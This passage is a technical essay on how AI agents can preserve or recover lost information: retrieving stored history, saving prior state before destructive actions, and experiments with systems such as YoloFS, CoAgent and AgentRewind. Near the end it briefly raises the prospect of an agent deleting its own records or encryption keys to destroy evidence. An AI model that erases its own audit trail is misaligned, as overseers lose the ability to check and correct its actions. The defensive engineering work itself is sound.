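In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) accept that compaction must sometimes lose needed information. They give the example of an agent that tosses coins with a tool and may later have to report the result of any one toss. If its summary has a fixed size, the agent must eventually be unable to report some results, because the space needed grows with the number of tosses. For example, 1,000 fair tosses have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a summary that preserves every result needs 1,000 bits.

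They reply that the agent needs access to the history but does not need to keep it in the context. The software can record every message and give the agent a tool for reading parts of the record. The agent can then look up toss 417 when someone asks for it.

Agents can often manage with very little context. On six benchmarks of long tasks, limiting it to between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, depending on the test, changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points compared with keeping the full history. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy changed by between −3.3 and +4.4 points. Even when the software compacted the context after every action, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 70.2 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, compared with 70.0 per cent with the full history.

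The claim about looking things up is based on tests with long documents. The agent received the documents as files and read only the parts it chose. It did about as well as with the full text in its context, and sometimes much better. But these tests used documents supplied with the task, not the agent's own history, and each question indicated what to look for.

A stored history therefore solves the problem only under several conditions. The software must save each message in full before compacting it. The record must survive, and it may not if the agent can delete files where it is stored. The agent also needs permission to read the record and a way to find the right passage. Finally, something has to prompt the agent to look. A question about toss 417 does so, but an agent that has forgotten the limit of seven retries may use three without checking the history.

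Salle and colleagues tested a version of this remedy in which their software saved the full history to a file before each compaction and included the file's location in the summary. No model did measurably better, and GPT-5.3-Codex's PaperBench score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. This is weak evidence against saving transcripts, because most of what the agents needed was already in their own files. A fairer test would use tasks in which the transcript holds the only copy of something important.

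KVMem, a system developed by Chai and colleagues, searches the agent's history automatically. It keeps the numerical state that the model computed when it first processed each part of the history. At each step, it selects the stored parts that seem most relevant and returns them to the model, so the agent doesn't have to suspect that anything is missing. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 48.4 per cent of cases with KVMem and 43.8 per cent with compaction alone. The system can still fail to retrieve a passage whose relevance isn't apparent, and when its storage is full, the current version goes back to compacting old history into text.

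Zahn and Chana propose storing each fact as a separate database entry that the agent looks up by subject and property. In their compaction tests, this method retrieved every fact and every project decision. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time when questions used unusual wording. But the database can return only the facts it contains. If software extracts the entries from a conversation and discards the rest, it must still select what to keep before anyone knows what will matter.

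## Keeping the evidence before acting

An agent can avoid part of this problem through prior-state capture, which means saving, before an action, whatever someone would need to reverse it. The action itself shows what to save. An agent about to overwrite the note can copy the text first, without having to predict which questions people will ask about the server.

### How much to save

The simplest method is to copy everything the action could change, but often much less is enough. A program that adds 1 to a counter does not need to save anything, because subtracting 1 reverses the step, but a program that sets the counter to 0 has to save the old value. A program that renames a large file only needs to save the old name to reverse the change.

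In general, the saved record has to supply only what the state after the action leaves open about the state before. Let X be the part of the earlier state that the repair must recover, Y everything the repairer can still consult after the action, and C the saved record. The repair is certain to succeed only if C and Y together determine X, so that H(X | C, Y) = 0. A record can't resolve more uncertainty than it contains, and therefore

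H(C) ≥ H(X | Y) − H(X | C, Y) = H(X | Y)

In the unread note example, X is the text and Y is a blank note and an idle server, so the record needs at least 3 bits. If a log shows whether the setting is even, 2 bits are enough. If there is a second copy of the note, the agent doesn't need to save anything.

A program that can work out the result of its action in advance can get close to this minimum by listing the earlier states that would have led to the same result and recording which one was real. In Landauer's three-element machine, the two results with a single predecessor need no record. For each of the other two, the program can label the three predecessors 0, 10 and 11. If all eight starting combinations are equally likely, the record takes 1.25 bits on average, compared with the theoretical minimum of 1.19. Bennett's history tape works on the same principle, with one entry for each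 step.

However, a minimal record depends on other information. The label 10 is useless without the result it refers to, whereas a full copy can be read on its own. The calculation also assumes that nobody else changes the state after the agent. If a colleague later edits the same file, the repairer needs to know both what the agent wrote and what was there before, or the repair may remove the colleague's work too.

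### When to save it, and where

The agent should save the state immediately before it acts. Suppose it copies the note at nine o'clock, a colleague corrects the setting from 4 to 5 at ten, and the agent overwrites the note at eleven. The copy still has the old setting of 4, and in the version of the example where the wrong setting is fatal, anyone who relies on the copy will destroy the server.

The agent also has to confirm that the copy exists before it continues. Waghmare and Sufi treat a destructive action as reversible only if the agent does this. Whoever deploys the agent must declare which state to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. If the agent can't confirm the copy, the action goes back to its original rating. The audit record of each action must identify the copy that justified it.

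A copy is useful only if it survives what the agent does next. A copy in the same folder as the original disappears if the agent clears the folder, and a copy in the agent's context may disappear when the software compacts the context. The safest place is storage where the agent can add records but not remove them.

Database systems have followed similar rules for decades. *ARIES* (Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, 1992) describes a recovery method based on write-ahead logging. Before the system replaces a page on disk with a changed version, it must save the information needed to undo the change in a log that survives a crash. After a crash, the system uses the log to reverse the changes of transactions that never finished. It logs these reversals too, so that it doesn't undo the same change twice if it crashes again during recovery. A log entry for a change to a counter can record just the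 amount added instead of the old page.

### Reversing a dropped database

Lyu and colleagues build the same order of events into the tools that their agents use. In their system, CoAgent, every tool that changes something has three parts. For a command that deletes a database, they work as follows:

1. The prepare step runs immediately before the change. It saves the database's structure and rows in a temporary folder provided by the coordinating software.
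2. The execute step deletes the database.
3. The reverse step is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state from what the first step saved. The software can run it at any time without consulting the agent.

The software needs the third step because the agents' changes can arrive in the wrong order. When they do, it undoes the changes that should have come later, starting with the last. If a tool can't have a reverse step, the software waits to run it until every agent ahead in the agreed order has finished.

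CoAgent has a separate language-model agent write these scripts. This agent may inspect the target system but not change it. In a test with 71 tasks on a computing cluster, the agent built 25 tools. Twelve of them changed the cluster, and the agent found an executable reverse step for all twelve. However, a script that runs may still not restore everything. For example, if a customer adds a row directly to the database between the prepare and execute steps, the saved copy won't contain that row.

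The software clears the temporary folder when the agent's session commits, which is when its changes become final. This limits storage use, but CoAgent can't reverse a deletion if someone discovers the next day that it was a mistake.

### Leaving the original in place

Software can also preserve the old state by leaving it in place and putting the new state somewhere else. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built after studying the 290 public reports, does this for files. When an agent opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies it, and the agent changes the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS hides it from the agent but leaves it on the disk. The changes are staged, so they reach the real files only if the user reviews and commits them. The agent can't commit or discard its own changes.

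YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. Zhong and colleagues point out that a rollback in ZFS or WAFL, two older file systems, discards everything after the restored snapshot, including the evidence of what went wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can inspect them and the agent can restore them if the rollback was a mistake. This protection ends with the session. If the user then rejects the changes, YoloFS clears the staged files and the journal of how they were made.

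To test whether agents would notice and undo damage, the researchers wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command had a destructive side effect. For example, a program for checking code style also deleted source files. Some commands were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose source code the agent didn't have. The researchers did not tell the agent, Claude Code running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to look for damage.

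With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and restored the files in 8 of the 11 tasks. Without it, the same agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and in the other one asked the user before running the command. In the three tasks where the agent with YoloFS did not correct the damage, it had seen the changes but considered them part of the job:

| Task | What the command did | How the agent interpreted it |
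|---|---|---|
| Deploy a program | Copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original | Normal for a deployment |
| Install a program | Replaced two configuration files with default values | Safe and expected for an installation |
| Repair a configuration | Reset two configuration files | Expected corrections |

The agent therefore had the evidence and the means of recovery, but no reason to think that the user would object. The changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them, but the test used an automated driver instead of a person and can't show whether people would have noticed. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, whereas in a large project a deleted file may be one entry in a list of thousands.

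A second test checked whether this protection interferes with ordinary work. It consisted of 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| System | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS prompts the user less often than Claude Code alone because it can let the agent change project files first and leave the review until the end. It still has to prompt the user before the agent reads something sensitive, since a snapshot can't undo a disclosure. YoloFS added little delay. Reading and writing a large staged file took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system, and committing more than 100,000 files after a long programming job added 3.5 seconds. YoloFS covers only files, not remote databases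 or cloud services.

Saving old versions does not always reduce approval requests by much. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless recorded sessions and counted how often a cautious policy would have required the user's approval. Saving old versions lowered the total from 1,904 to 1,903, because they let it replace approval only for certain additions to private files.

### When the saved copy is correct but the repair is not

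Even with a perfect copy of the earlier state, a repair can go wrong if other changes have been made since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this by having an agent edit a text file and, in some cases, having a second writer edit it afterwards. They compared three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restores the whole old file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, identifies the agent's changes and tries to undo only those. They used four versions of the file, with different character sets and line endings.

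| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored (4 of 4) | Original restored (4 of 4) | Original restored (4 of 4) |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work erased (4 of 4) | No repair; later work kept (4 of 4) | Agent's edit removed; later work kept (4 of 4) |
| Someone edited the same line | Later work erased (4 of 4) | No repair; later work kept (4 of 4) | No repair; later work kept (4 of 4) |

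Restoring the whole file always returned it to its exact original state, so this method would pass any test that checks only for restoration. But it also destroyed any work someone had done on the file in the meantime. In a fourth scenario, the software could not save the old file, and it never made the edit.

Their tests with Git show how easy it is to save too little. Git can hold three versions of the same file: one in the last commit, one in the working folder, and a staged one that will go into the next commit. If a programmer stages a file and then keeps editing it, the staged and working versions differ. A reset command can remove the staged version. Adding the file again to undo the reset stages the working version, so the earlier staged version did not return in either of the two test cases. To reverse the reset reliably, the agent would have had to save the staged version separately.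 Git may still have held the lost text in an internal object that its normal commands don't list. The comparison excluded such objects, so it doesn't show whether the text was destroyed.

Undoing a commit also had two unexpected results. If the commit had completed a merge, undoing it restored the files but not the markers showing that the merge was in progress. If a colleague had since added another commit, the instruction to undo the latest one removed the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file remained on disk.

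In SQLite, a small database system, deleting a table that the agent had created restored the database to its original state, but also deleted any row that someone had added to the table in the meantime. A more careful method saved the old value of a single row and wrote it back only if the row still held the agent's value. This worked when nobody had touched the database or when someone had changed a different row. If someone had changed the same row, the method left the newer value alone.

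The Git and SQLite experiments are very small, covering 16 situations with two sample texts each. Repeating them gave identical results, as expected from programs with fixed behaviour. The researchers chose situations where they suspected problems, and the writers took turns instead of working at the same time. The results therefore can't show how often recovery fails in practice. They do prove that some standard undo commands fail under ordinary conditions, since one example is enough to establish that.

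### Repairs that destroy evidence

A repair is an action like any other, so it can also destroy information. Someone who has just deleted a file by accident may install a recovery program on the same disk. Many file systems delete a file by marking its space as free, and the contents remain until something else uses that space. Suppose the file occupied 1,000 blocks on a disk with a million free ones, and the recovery program writes 10,000 blocks to free space at random. About 990 of the file's blocks should survive, but the chance that all of them do is only

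0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about 1 in 23,000. Most of a plain text would still be readable, whereas an encrypted archive might be useless. Real file systems don't choose blocks at random, but the safe course is to stop writing to the disk and run the recovery program from another one.

Restarting a failed machine is a similar case. It may get the service running again, but it erases the contents of working memory, which may be the only evidence of why the machine failed. RFC 3227, a set of guidelines on collecting evidence after a security incident that Brezinski and Killalea wrote in 2002, recommends starting with whatever will disappear soonest. Its order of volatility runs:

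1. processor registers and cache;
2. working memory, the list of running programs and current network tables;
3. temporary file systems;
4. disks;
5. logs held on other machines;
6. the physical configuration and network layout;
7. archival media.

The guidelines advise against shutting a machine down before evidence collection is complete, and warn that an attacker may have changed the shutdown scripts to destroy evidence.

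Sometimes two repairs are both necessary but work in only one order. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a test task in which an agent gets a Git repository with two problems. Somebody has committed passwords to its history, and several people's unfinished work survives only in old commits that no branch refers to. Removing the passwords completely involves clearing out such commits, which would permanently destroy the unfinished work. The agent can complete both repairs if it puts that work back on a branch first.

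### Rolling back an agent without losing what it learned

When an agent has gone wrong over many steps, returning it and its files to an earlier point can undo a lot of damage at once. But the agent also loses its memory of the failed attempt, so it may well make the same mistake again.

AgentRewind, a system built by Zhuang and colleagues, keeps a separate record of the agent's context and workspace files at each step. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a short account of what it has learned. The system then restores the context and files from that point and adds the account to the context.

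In one case, an agent destroyed evidence it needed. It had to repair a program for reading astronomical images and list a set of test files, six of which were deliberately damaged. It ran the listing tool in the wrong mode, which replaced the six damaged files with valid ones. An agent without AgentRewind later made new damaged files. The program correctly rejected them, but their contents differed from the originals, and the task failed. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, then went back to the point just before it and recovered the original files. Its account of the first attempt recorded what the wrong mode had done, so it used the right one and completed the task.

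The researchers tested the system on 82 long engineering tasks with GPT-5.4, and then removed one part at a time:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files and context restored, but no account of the failed attempt | 51.2% |
| Account kept and files restored, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Account kept and context restored, but not the files | 43.9% |

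Rewinding without an account of the failed attempt was worse than not rewinding at all. Part of that nine-task difference may be chance, because repeated runs of the same task often ended differently. The 30-task gap between 87.8 and 51.2 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance. The worst result came from restoring the agent's context but not its files, so that its memory no longer matched them.

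In another test, the researchers took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each with and without AgentRewind. The agent completed 30 per cent of the tasks with it and 8 per cent without it. A program checked each submission and described the first requirement it failed to meet, an advantage that agents often lack in real work. AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace, so it does not undo messages the agent has sent or changes it has made to outside services.

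Keeping information across a rollback is risky because some of it stops being true. Suppose an agent reads "5" on the note, erases it, and then rolls back to a point before it read the note. "The right setting is 5" is still true, but "the note is blank" is now false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to separate the two kinds of statement. The system keeps the goal, general facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and an analysis of the latest failure. It leaves out descriptions of the agent's current situation, which have to come from the restored state. If an observation depended on an action that the rollback has undone, the agent should treat it as history and check it again.

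On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, the full system completed 76.75 per cent of tasks with the model DeepSeek-V3. It completed 70.48 per cent when it only kept the lessons, and 69.37 per cent when it only restored the state. A standard agent that did neither completed 67.89 per cent, so restoring the state alone helped very little. Across three models and three benchmarks, the full system had the highest success rate in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, a method that only reflects on its failures did slightly better, with 52.63 per cent against 50.66.

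In both systems, a language model summarizes the failed attempt, and the summary can omit the detail that matters, as compaction does. Keeping the complete record of the attempt outside the context, as YoloFS does for files, would make it possible to look that detail up.

### When a copy is worth making

An agent can't copy everything before every step, so it needs some way of deciding. Suppose the server is worth 1,000 and there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will have to start it using the note. In the fatal version, losing the note cuts the chance of success from 1 to 1/8, so overwriting it without a copy has an expected cost of

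0.01 × (1 − 1/8) × 1,000 = 8.75

If a copy costs 1, it is worth making, and would be even if the chance of needing the note were much smaller, down to 1 in 875, or about 0.11 per cent.

The result depends on what else could replace the note:

| Situation | Expected cost of losing the note | Is a copy costing 1 worth making? |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal version, no other evidence | 8.75 | Yes |
| Fatal version, and a log shows whether the setting is even | 7.50 | Yes |
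| Fatal version, and an independent backup works 95 per cent of the time | 0.44 | No |
| Harmless version, each attempt costs 1 | 0.035 | No |

In the last row, losing the note raises the average number of attempts from 1 to 4.5, but there is only a 1 per cent chance that anyone will have to make any. An agent that copied every file before changing it would waste effort on cases like this, while one that judged an action only by whether it damaged the server would never make a copy.

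The probability of needing the note is the weakest part of the calculation because the agent usually has to guess it. But the agent doesn't need an exact figure. In the fatal version, it only has to judge whether the probability is clearly above or below 1 in 875.

### The costs of keeping records

A copy adds storage costs for as long as it is kept, on top of the cost of making it. If storing the note costs 0.01 a day, keeping it for another day is worthwhile only if the chance of needing it that day is more than 1 in 87,500. A large database costs far more to save than a one-digit note, and a copy that takes an hour to make delays the action by an hour.

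Old copies can also mislead. In a browser test by Waghmare and Sufi, a web page saved a draft after the first edit but not after later ones. When they closed the page and opened its address again, all three browsers showed the first edit instead of the final text. Someone who doesn't remember the final text could easily mistake the old draft for the latest one. A copy should therefore have a date and a description of what it records, and the agent should compare it with any other evidence before relying on it.

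A copy of private information can leak whether or not anyone ever needs it for a repair. Suppose a leak of the note would cost 10,000 and the copy raises the chance of a leak by 0.1 percentage points. This adds 10 to the copy's expected cost, bringing it to 11, which is more than the 8.75 it saves. If better protection reduced the added risk to 0.01 percentage points, the total would be 2 and the copy would be worthwhile again.

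Some actions are meant to destroy information. In the repository with the leaked passwords, the agent has to remove every trace of them. A snapshot from before the cleanup would make the cleanup reversible, but it would also preserve the passwords. The law can also require deletion. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, and a forgotten backup can put an organisation in breach of it. The regulation makes exceptions, for example where an organisation needs the data for a legal claim, so an organisation may have to delete a record at one time and have reason to keep it at another.

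Encryption makes it easier to keep evidence for as long as a repair may need it and then destroy it on a fixed date. If the software encrypts each saved copy with a separate key and keeps that key in only one place, deleting the key makes the copy unreadable everywhere, including in old backups. The agent whose actions are recorded should not be able to delete the keys, because it could then destroy the evidence in a single step.
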